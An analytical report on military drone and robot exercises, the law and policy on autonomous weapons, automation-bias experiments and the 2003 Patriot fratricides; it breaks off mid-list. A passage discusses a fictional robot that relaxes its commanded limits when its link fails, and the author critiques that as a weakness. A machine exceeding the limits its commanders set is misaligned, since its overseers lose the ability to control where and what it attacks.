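Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company of Bradley fighting vehicles in the brigade, responded to the newspaper in a Task & Purpose article, *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. He accepts that his side lost Bradleys and tanks but denies that heavy armour was a liability.

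Reconnaissance drones were already overhead when Watson's vehicles drove through the only gate into the training area. Watson says his company first spent several days preparing a defence, without the counter-drone equipment it would have wanted, although newspaper reports describe the Americans as attacking. Within hours, the crews were spreading out and parking under thick trees. He expected the Ukrainians to watch the roads and tracks, so he led his platoons through steep gullies and across 40-degree slopes, but the Ukrainians still found them.

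Watson concludes that armour made the company "mobile, protected, and dangerous". The evidence for mobility is good, because the vehicles crossed that ground. Protection is harder to judge in an exercise where a drone only has to come close to score. Armour would stop shell splinters and some drones in war, but the scoring at Hohenfels couldn't show how many. Watson also writes that only troops on the ground could exploit what the drones saw, which is hard to reconcile with his own brigade's figures. He isn't neutral, because he is defending his soldiers' performance, but he was there, while the newspaper relied on unnamed officials and one participant.

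His most useful observation may be that the skies cleared of drones when his soldiers went after the Nemesis crews themselves. The whole brigade made the enemy's drone control posts a priority target.

On the sixth day, the Americans went on the offensive and the Ukrainians joined them. The brigade used more than 700 drones in this phase. This overwhelmed its command systems, and nobody could tell how many drones were in the air. Commanders stopped trying to direct individual drones and instead gave each drone unit a set of priorities.

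The exercise ended with two simultaneous attacks through dense forest, about 6 km apart. According to Ziegelhofer and his officers, the enemy couldn't tell which attack was the main one and stopped neither. Tanks and drones evidently worked well together. But by then the enemy had lost its best pilots to the Americans, and under the return rule the brigade had got back vehicles it would have lost in a war.

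Something similar happened a year earlier at Hedgehog in Estonia, in May 2025, when Ukrainian drone crews defeated a mechanised attack by several thousand troops, including British and Estonian soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*. In ArmyInform's *War doctrines are aging faster than non warring countries can react* (2026), a Nemesis platoon commander called Nik recalls that the infantry sometimes scattered when a drone approached and sometimes didn't. The Estonian organisers had set out to overload the troops as quickly as possible.

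Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* warns against dismissing such exercises as one-offs, and two similar results are harder to dismiss than one. The results are not fully independent, since Nemesis took part in both exercises. Russia's army is one of the few with pilots as practiced as Nemesis's.

### Robots on one side only in Latvia

At Crystal Arrow, held in Latvia in May 2026, the surprise was the opposing force's wheeled ground robots, which NATO supplied. The defenders had only aerial drones. Lieutenant Colonel Andris Brūveris, who led the opposing force, told Military Times that both sides were battalions of the same Latvian brigade and that neither had worked with ground robots before.

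Brūveris's soldiers learned to operate the robots in two or three days, and Ukrainian veterans were among their teachers. After two days of reconnaissance, they attacked and pushed back the defenders' flanks. Brūveris says his side did this with robots and drones, without the opposing troops meeting directly.

He made particular use of Ark-1, a four-wheeled robot so small that some trainees laughed at it as a toy. It can scout a road, then carry a 15 kg anti-tank mine into a target at more than 40 km/h, about three times the speed of the ground robots that RUSI's researchers described in Ukraine. The opposing force used it to scout up to 15 km away, even when the wind was too strong for drones, and to remove a road obstacle that the defenders were guarding.

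But the dense forest interfered with the Starlink satellite signal that carried the robots' commands, so Brūveris had to plan his line of advance around tree cover. A tank commander who wants robots in front would face a dilemma, because the trees that hid Watson's Bradleys from drones could also cut the robots off from their operators.

Crystal Arrow is better evidence of how a battalion copes with an unfamiliar weapon than of how well the weapon works against an enemy who expects it. NATO's Brigadier General Chris Gent said the organisers deliberately exposed friendly troops to the weapon so that they would understand the threat and how to counter it. The defenders may therefore do much better next time.

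The praise for the robots also comes mainly from the commander who used them and from their manufacturers' staff, and NATO paid for the journalists' travel. Brūveris's most persuasive evidence is that when the organisers borrowed the robots for a demonstration in the middle of the fight, his company commanders all wanted to know when they would get them back.

### What is left of the case for armour

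Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Steadman, who commands a cavalry squadron in a US armoured brigade, told reporters in July 2026 that the inability to defeat drones was the brigade's "biggest capability gap", according to DefenseScoop. He had just taken part in an exercise in California and said the brigade wouldn't be able to keep manoeuvring without a quick answer to enemy drones. His brigade commander, Colonel Alexis Perez-Cruz, said units at their level didn't have enough counter-drone technology. DefenseScoop also visited 4th Infantry Division units in Colorado, and none reported having counter-drone equipment of their own.

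Perez-Cruz was also replying to an essay by Amos Fox, a retired lieutenant colonel, who warned that the armour branch could "be dead by 2035" if it didn't change. Perez-Cruz argues that when deception, electronic warfare and firepower create a brief opening, only armoured formations can break through quickly and hold the ground on a large scale.

This argument assumes that somebody has already created the opening, but Steadman doubts the brigade can do that without better defences against drones. Spreading out helped his scouts, as it had helped Watson's company, but tanks have to come together to break through a defended line, which makes them easier to find. In Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, also see observation and long-range fire as a threat to massed forces. They would send autonomous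 machines ahead to find the enemy and a usable route.

The exercises suggest that a brigade will quickly lose many of its tanks and other armoured vehicles if it moves them in the open while skilled drone crews are watching. It is not known whether a different kind of force would have taken the same ground with fewer losses. LB.ua reports that an army official said the new mobile brigades, which have the latest equipment and tactics, had done much better in exercises. But to show that their equipment was the reason, the army would have to send both kinds of brigade against the same opponent on the same ground.

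### The test design of Capstone 6

Capstone 6 had a stronger design than most exercises. The 4th Infantry Division and its allies faced the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which didn't follow a script. According to Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, more than 100 assessors collected figures and impressions, which analysts used to judge how mature each technology was. Dedicated assessors are valuable because soldiers in a fight tend to remember the dramatic moments and forget how often routine problems occurred, such as having to restart a tablet.

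More than 100 other people ran a simulation alongside the live battle. In a war, a division would receive messages from other divisions beside it and a corps above it. The simulation team imitated these neighbours and part of the enemy force, and could vary the number of messages to test whether NGC2 could handle them. Simulation is a cheap way to load a network, but it can't show whether a drone would find a tank. It also leaves out human errors, such as a battalion mistyping its own position, unless somebody programs them in.

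The simulation was less developed for electronic attack. The opposing force jammed real radios, but the army is still working out how to simulate networks blocked or weakened by the enemy. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the simulation, hopes to model these effects more fully by the next experiment. At Capstone 6, some simulated units may have kept reporting when real ones would have gone silent, as Greywolf's crews chose to do. If so, the division's commander had a more complete picture than he could expect in a war.

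### Safety rules and a fence

Even in free play, soldiers follow rules that a real enemy would ignore. The three-colour airspace plan that Laga describes was meant for Combined Resolve, and its red setting grounds all small drones. If the organisers applied it to both sides, one emergency helicopter flight would have temporarily spared the tanks from drones. Armies in peacetime also have to limit jamming that could reach civilian phones or aircraft, which makes drones easier to operate.

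The training area also distorts the results. It measures 14 by 27 km, and the Ukrainians knew which gate the brigade would use. No point in the area is much more than 15 km from the centre, so a crew at the centre with a drone like the Bolt-M could in theory reach all of it. In a war, the brigade might have many approaches to choose from, but the drones could also follow it much further. Watson also mentions the price of the German trees that his Bradleys risked damaging, which would probably matter little to a crew under fire.

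These distortions don't all favour the same side, so an analyst can't simply take a fixed percentage off the drones' score.

### Good news travels first

Armies decide what to publicise. In *Multi-Domain Sensor Fusion*, an official DVIDS story from May 2026, Ziegelhofer explains how the right data help a commander decide faster than the enemy. The press reported his brigade's losses to drones in August, citing unnamed sources. British generals have talked a good deal about how fast ASGARD made targeting at Hedgehog, but it was the Wall Street Journal that reported the defeat of a force with British troops at the same exercise.

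Officers are often franker when they write for one another. Ziegelhofer's team published its own losses in a professional journal. ARMOR reported more than 40 misidentifications at an earlier Combined Resolve, 25-01, including cases in which an American brigade reported friendly BTRs (Soviet-designed wheeled troop carriers) as enemy vehicles. The count is welcome, but it is hard to judge without the total number of sightings, since 40 mistakes in 100 sightings would be alarming and 40 in 5,000 would be very good.

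At Saber Junction in September 2026, about half of an American airborne brigade's engagements began with contact by a drone, a US Army official said in the Associated Press article *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills in Germany*. The figure is evidence that the brigade used its drones a lot, but it doesn't show how many of those engagements the brigade won.

Manufacturers have even more reason to mention only successes. ARX Robotics sent eight GEREON ground robots to Capstone 6 to scout, jam, detect drones, bring supplies and evacuate casualties. The company says they operated around the clock and completed every scenario, Army Technology reports. This may well be true, but a robot can complete a scenario even if an operator has to dig it out of the sand twice, and the company's claim doesn't include the number of runs or how often people had to help.

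### Thirty runs without a failure

A robot can complete 30 independent runs without a failure and still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. A robot that fails one run in 20 would achieve it about 21% of the time, and one that fails one run in ten would achieve it about 4% of the time.

Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as plausible if it would produce the observed result at least 5% of the time. By that standard, 30 perfect runs still allow a true failure rate of about 10%. A quick way to estimate the limit is to divide three by the number of runs, which works well for 30 or more:

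| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if each of the eight GEREONs had made one perfect run, their true failure rate could still be almost a third. Each step of a strike may need to be about 99% reliable, and demonstrating that would take around 300 runs of every step without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. Thirty trips along the same track on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to 30, because the sand, heat and radio conditions are the same each time. Free play has a related weakness, because a brigade fights only a few battles in an exercise and both sides learn between them, so the second battle isn't a repeat of the first. An army therefore needs many cheap trials of each part as well as a few hard fights with the whole force.

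A small test can still be informative if readers know how small it was. The US Army Research Laboratory had 13 soldiers operate a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and shared drones in a two-week simulation against a human-controlled enemy. The soldiers' ratings of their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. Military Times reports the number of soldiers and the conditions, and points out that the study didn't show a real brigade manoeuvring with autonomous machines.

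### What an army would have to publish

Outsiders who want to judge an exercise would need at least the following:

- how often each machine attempted its task, how often it failed and how often a person had to help it
- how many drones each side launched, and how many it lost to enemy fire, jamming and accidents
- how many vehicles each side started with, how many "died", and how often the same ones came back
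- the rules for awarding hits, including how many drone strikes a tank could survive and how its crew got credit for shooting down a drone
- what each side knew beforehand, what equipment it had, which safety rules restricted it, and when anyone changed sides
- how many real targets there were, how many the force found, and how many of its reports were wrong
- when the clock started and stopped for each time given, with the same measurement for a comparable force without the new equipment

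Some of this information would help an enemy, especially a list of the vehicles the software misses or the kinds of jamming that work. The scoring rules and the number of runs are much less sensitive. An army could let a parliamentary auditor or analysts from an allied country examine the full records, including the secret figures, and publish only their verdict.

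## What do the rules require of the humans?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, holds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks responsible for them. If software mistakes a tractor for a tank in an exercise, an observer notes the error, but in a war somebody may have to answer for the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that software can do technical tasks but that people must judge whether an attack is lawful.

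### The duties before a howitzer fires

Suppose a drone's software reports an enemy self-propelled gun beside a barn, and an allied howitzer battery is within range.

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The gun qualifies by its nature, but the barn might qualify only while enemy troops are using it. The battery may also attack the gun's crew, but not soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

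If a family lives in the farmhouse next door, the rule of proportionality applies, and the commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no agreed formula for weighing harm to civilians against the value of destroying a howitzer. The commander must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as a cut power line that stops a hospital's pumps.

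The duty of precaution requires people to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose a weapon and a moment that reduce the danger to civilians, and to call off the attack if they learn it would be unlawful. To reduce that danger, they might use one guided shell instead of ten ordinary ones, or wait until an enemy gun has driven away from a farm.

These judgments are harder to make for an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at that moment, so the user has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. The paper acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If the weapon searches a square 2 km wide for half an hour, a car that was 20 km away at the start can be inside the square by the end, and a commander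 who checked the square beforehand would not know about it.

The ICRC wants strict limits on area, duration and types of target. It considers tanks and other objects that are military by nature much less risky targets than lorries, because a tank stays a military objective while a requisitioned lorry may soon be carrying refugees.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Britain and Australia have joined, requires states to check whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

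Reviewers check whether the weapon is specifically banned, as blinding lasers are, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether troops can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects in the conditions it is meant for. When the weapon is autonomous, reviewers spend most of their effort on that last question. The answer depends on what the software looks for, how well the sensors detect it, how reliably the software responds and how accurately the weapon strikes. Lawyers therefore need the kind of test results that armies rarely publish. States don't have to publish the reviews either, and no international body checks them.

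Software updates make review harder. Soldiers can adapt Dstl's ANVIL system to new targets in 24 hours, which is probably too little time for a full legal review each time. American policy on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. Adding pickup trucks to the target list should count as a substantial change, but adding one more model of howitzer might not.

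The ICRC regards a weapon as unlawful by nature if users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do. It includes machine-learning weapons whose behaviour can change unforeseeably during an attack, and thinks complex swarms would probably qualify too, because commanders could predict their behaviour only as probabilities. The argument about swarms is open to challenge, because gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land within a given distance of the target, and nobody considers howitzers unlawful for that reason. But gunners have measured that spread over many thousands of rounds, and nobody has comparable figures for a swarm facing an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

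### What the official texts say

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that shoot at objects, such as incoming drones, to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

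Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits beforehand. A defence ministry rulebook from November 2024 sets out how staff should put the policy into practice.

Australia told the Geneva talks in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control" that covers a weapon's whole life, from design and testing to training, rules of engagement and the investigation of incidents. On this view, humans can exercise their judgment across these stages instead of all at one moment.

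NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and the alliance has no office that approves its members' weapons.

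The American text is the least settled. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva (*El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*). A new directive could change the wording compared here. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

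### Three ways to order the same strike

The official texts are easier to compare if the commander of the howitzer battery can choose between three arrangements. No government has published a ruling on such a case, so the table is a reading of the wording:

| Arrangement | United States (2023) | Britain | Australia | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer checks the drone's picture and approves each fire mission | Allowed without the special senior review | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
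| For 30 minutes, the system fires at any self-propelled gun its software finds in a set square, while an officer watches and can stop it | Needs senior approval before development and fielding | Allowed if the supervision and limits suit the context | Allowed if the controls as a whole are sufficient | Allowed if someone is clearly responsible and can stop it |
| The same, but jamming has cut the officer's link | Needs the same approval, and the system must stop or ask for input if it can't keep to its limits | Possible if the limits alone are enough | Possible if the earlier controls are enough | Doubtful unless the system can shut itself down |

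None of the texts bans any of these outright. The main difference is that the American directive specifies who must approve the weapon and what it should do if it can't keep to its limits, while the British phrase leaves more to whoever judges the context. In a coalition, each nation's rules of engagement may add restrictions.

The ICRC's proposed treaty would be stricter. It would allow the supervised search only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, and would forbid the commander from adding lorries or soldiers to the target list.

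The American directive may also leave a gap, because it excludes unarmed platforms and unguided munitions. In this case the drone is unarmed and the shell may be unguided. An official could argue that the drone, software and howitzer together form an autonomous weapon system, and that would be the sensible interpretation if nobody approves the individual missions. But if a person approves each one, the software that finds and ranks the targets may fall entirely outside the directive, and the ICRC's paper also excludes such decision aids. Most of the AI in allied exercises is of this kind, though the basic duties still apply to the people who use it.

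Suppliers can also add conditions. Staff at African Lion used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over the company's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons. A person approved the target in that drill, so it did not involve the use Anthropic had refused. But the dispute shows that a headquarters may depend on software whose maker and main customer disagree about its use.

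### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the system can act without approval, but the human supervises it and can intervene. The US military is preparing to use the second arrangement more. Revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes people in the loop as current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The two statements can both be true if the official meant current practice, but the official didn't define "critical".

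Neither phrase specifies what the person has to know. One officer might watch the gun beside the barn for ten minutes, read a report on the farmhouse and talk to the drone operator. Another might see a box labelled "self-propelled gun, 87%" and have five seconds to press a button. Both are in the loop, but only the first has had a real chance to notice the family next door.

The phrases also don't specify how much time the person has. With a howitzer, a supervisor can intervene only until the gun fires, because nobody can recall an ordinary shell. If the system takes ten seconds to aim after choosing a target, the supervisor has ten seconds to understand the situation and decide whether to object. If it finds three targets at once, the supervisor has to check all three in that time.

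A useful rule would state the minimum information and time each person must have, and the maximum number of targets each can be given. The American directive doesn't set a minimum time, but it does require displays that trained operators can easily understand and that show which actions the operators and the system will each perform.

### Control, command or handling?

Campaigners have long called for "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier studies to identify its four usual elements: the operator has the training and information to make a sound decision, someone has the ability and time to intervene, the system is predictable and reliable, and a framework for accountability covers the system from design to retirement. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, stresses that users can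 be held responsible for a weapon only if they understand how it functions.

The main objections are that nobody has agreed on a precise definition, and that jamming can make intervention impossible when a force most needs its machines to keep working. Hepworth and colleagues, most of whom work at Australian universities, add that control tends to become micromanagement and wastes the speed of autonomous machines. This is a little unfair, since their own definition of control doesn't require steering the machine. A commander can also exercise some control beforehand by restricting the area and the targets.

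They propose "meaningful human command" instead. It follows mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but leave the method to them. A machine would receive its orders in the same way. This would fit how Western armies already work and let the machine continue when its link failed. They argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's use.

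In a fictional example, a ground robot carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and tells the robot to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7%. The robot's message doesn't get through, so it relaxes the limit and takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

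The paper presents this as a success, but it also shows the proposal's greatest weakness, because the robot exceeded its limits at the one moment when nobody could stop it. That was probably the right choice for an unarmed ambulance. A howitzer system that treated its limits the same way might fire at a gun just outside its permitted square, where a friendly patrol was hiding. The American directive would require an armed system to break off or ask an operator. Command by prior limits is therefore much safer if the machine may relax some limits, such as travel time, but never those on where and what it may attack.

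The person held responsible may also have done nothing wrong. If a commander sets sensible limits and the software still directs fire at an ambulance because of an unknown flaw, it would be unfair to punish the commander. Investigators would also have to look at the people who tested and approved the system.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) compares autonomous machines to working dogs and their users to handlers. A handler can't fully explain a dog's behaviour but is responsible for knowing what it does well, what distracts it and when to keep it on the lead. This comparison should encourage armies to train people with a particular system rather than just give them a manual. Wood also separates trust in a machine's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A targeting system that strikes less often may deserve more moral trust if its designers made it hold back near civilians.

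Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point. The analogy's biggest weakness for recognition software may be that a handler gets to know one dog over years, while an army can replace a drone's model overnight. After a big update, the handler in effect has a different dog. Thousands of drones can also share the same flaw, unlike dogs.

The battery commander could follow all three ideas at once by setting the limits beforehand, working with operators who know the software's weaknesses, and keeping the power to stop it while the link holds. Their supporters disagree mainly about what should happen when the link fails. Supporters of strong human control would have the guns stop, while supporters of command would let them continue within the orders already given.

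### Does faster targeting leave less time for the law?

Critics of networks such as ASGARD fear that faster decisions will leave too little time for checks. A commander who can approve a strike in a minute may come under pressure to do so. More strikes also create more chances for error, even if each one is checked as carefully as before. And if a program such as PRIISM presents a finished legal assessment, a lawyer may simply confirm it.

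Defenders of faster targeting also have a good case. Old information is dangerous because a picture taken two hours ago doesn't show who is in the farmhouse now. A quick strike on the gun may save the troops it is shelling. Software can remind tired staff of a nearby school and record who approved what.

The effect of a faster targeting process on verification depends largely on which steps it shortens. Suppose the old process took two hours, of which staff spent ten minutes checking the target and the rest waiting and retyping. A 12-minute process could keep all ten minutes of checking and use fresher information, but a three-minute process could not. The law sets no minimum time, but if an army could feasibly wait and look again, urgency is a poor excuse for not doing so. The British Army could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long its staff spend on verification with and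 without ASGARD.

### The Geneva decision

The countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 they agreed to have a group of government experts draw up an international instrument within two years. The conference did not decide whether it should be legally binding, and the experts will make a recommendation on that too. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, while the UN's disarmament chief said one was still possible.

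The experts can build on a report that an earlier group adopted in September. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But states such as Russia and the United States had the text weakened, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The American directive, which the government can rewrite whenever it likes, itself calls for reliable and traceable AI, so the United States evidently objects less to these qualities than to an international text that includes them.

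An earlier draft also restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The restriction was gone by July, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The restriction would matter a great deal for land warfare, because it would let software select a howitzer but not the civilian truck that brings its shells.

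Countries also disagree about what "control" means. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the earlier group, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles Britain's wording. The chair had already asked whether people could exercise this control before a weapon selects its target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Turkey said the final report's wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia wanted each state to choose its own form of control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). If that view prevails, all three arrangements for the howitzer could count as human control.

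The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a result. Some observers and former officers suggest negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. That could produce stricter rules, but the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban. If Britain joined an autonomous weapons treaty and the United States did not, a British officer in an American-led headquarters could be unable to request a strike that an American colleague could lawfully order.

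## Can the person who approves a strike catch the machine's mistakes?

A person can catch some of them, but only under the right conditions. Suppose software reports an enemy howitzer at the edge of a wood and an officer has to approve the strike. To make a useful check, the officer needs four things:

- information that doesn't come from the same software, such as the raw video, a second sensor or a call to the nearest troops
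- enough time to look at it
- the competence to recognise a howitzer from above and to know which mistakes this software tends to make
- the freedom to refuse, without a superior treating every refusal as a delay

Without all four, approval can become "the illusion of human judgment", a phrase quoted by Breaking Defense. Soldiers often lack at least two of these. Wood notes that they usually have very little time to decide and may be unable to get outside help.

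### The approval at African Lion

The African Lion drill included such an approval. Dozens of staff sat in front of a large screen at the operations centre, according to CBS News. The public accounts leave most of the conditions for a useful check unclear:

| Condition | What CBS News reports | What public accounts omit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Staff far from the mock battlefield could question Maven | Whether the approver saw the original pictures or only Maven's version of events |
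| Time | The decision took three minutes | How much of that went on checking, and how many other targets were waiting |
| Competence | Military staff ran the operations centre | The approver's training, and whether they knew how often the software was wrong |
| Freedom to refuse | One officer at the exercise said they would never be comfortable delegating such a decision to a computer | Whether anyone refused a target, and whether any target was wrong |

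Querying Maven is useful, but its answers can repeat an error if they rely on the same data used to identify the target. In an exercise where every target is genuine, an officer can get a perfect record by approving everything. The organisers could have tested the officer by including a friendly vehicle or an empty field among the proposed targets, but the public accounts don't mention this.

### What experiments show about automation bias

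Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in about 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

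In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew very little about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

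However, the participants were bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice from a supposedly well-tested adviser, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52%.

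In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, wrong advice from the AI misled the cadets an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made hardly any difference to the civilians.

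The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45% of these rounds. This figure is probably misleading because it apparently includes rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about 44% of rounds, so roughly 520 easier rounds had AI advice in total, and they count 516. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

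The cadets' result is encouraging, but it is hard to apply to a tank crew or a fire-control team:

- The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Staff reviewing a drone's detections often see the machine's label first.
- About half the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A good targeting program may therefore be harder to check than a mediocre one.
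- The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alarm. A reviewer who receives only the flagged pictures has no chance to spot a tank that the software missed.
- The survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody was shooting at the cadets.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more training in AI, but they were also better at identifying aircraft. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

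Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. They suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and more senior officers, who would be closer to the people in a real fire direction centre. Experience may not protect them from this bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

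### How Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar detects aircraft and missiles, and its computers classify them and show them as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people.

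Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was heading straight for them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

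The crew's second source of information was the missing IFF reply, but it couldn't independently confirm that the aircraft was a missile, because the computer had partly based that classification on it. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning the airmen. The battery also lacked the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

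The British inquiry criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. It also found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. (If it had been a missile, of course, waiting might have killed the crew.)

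DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent. This is compatible with the British findings, because a crew can follow rules correctly even when the rules are bad.

After this incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed in early April. Radar interference made the system show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as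 it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

A human was in the loop, but the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would do. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its investigation.

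Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, therefore called the missile defence a substantial success. But two of the 11 engagements hit allies. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen. Software that searches for a few tanks among many tractors has the same problem.

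The inquiries mainly recommended these changes:

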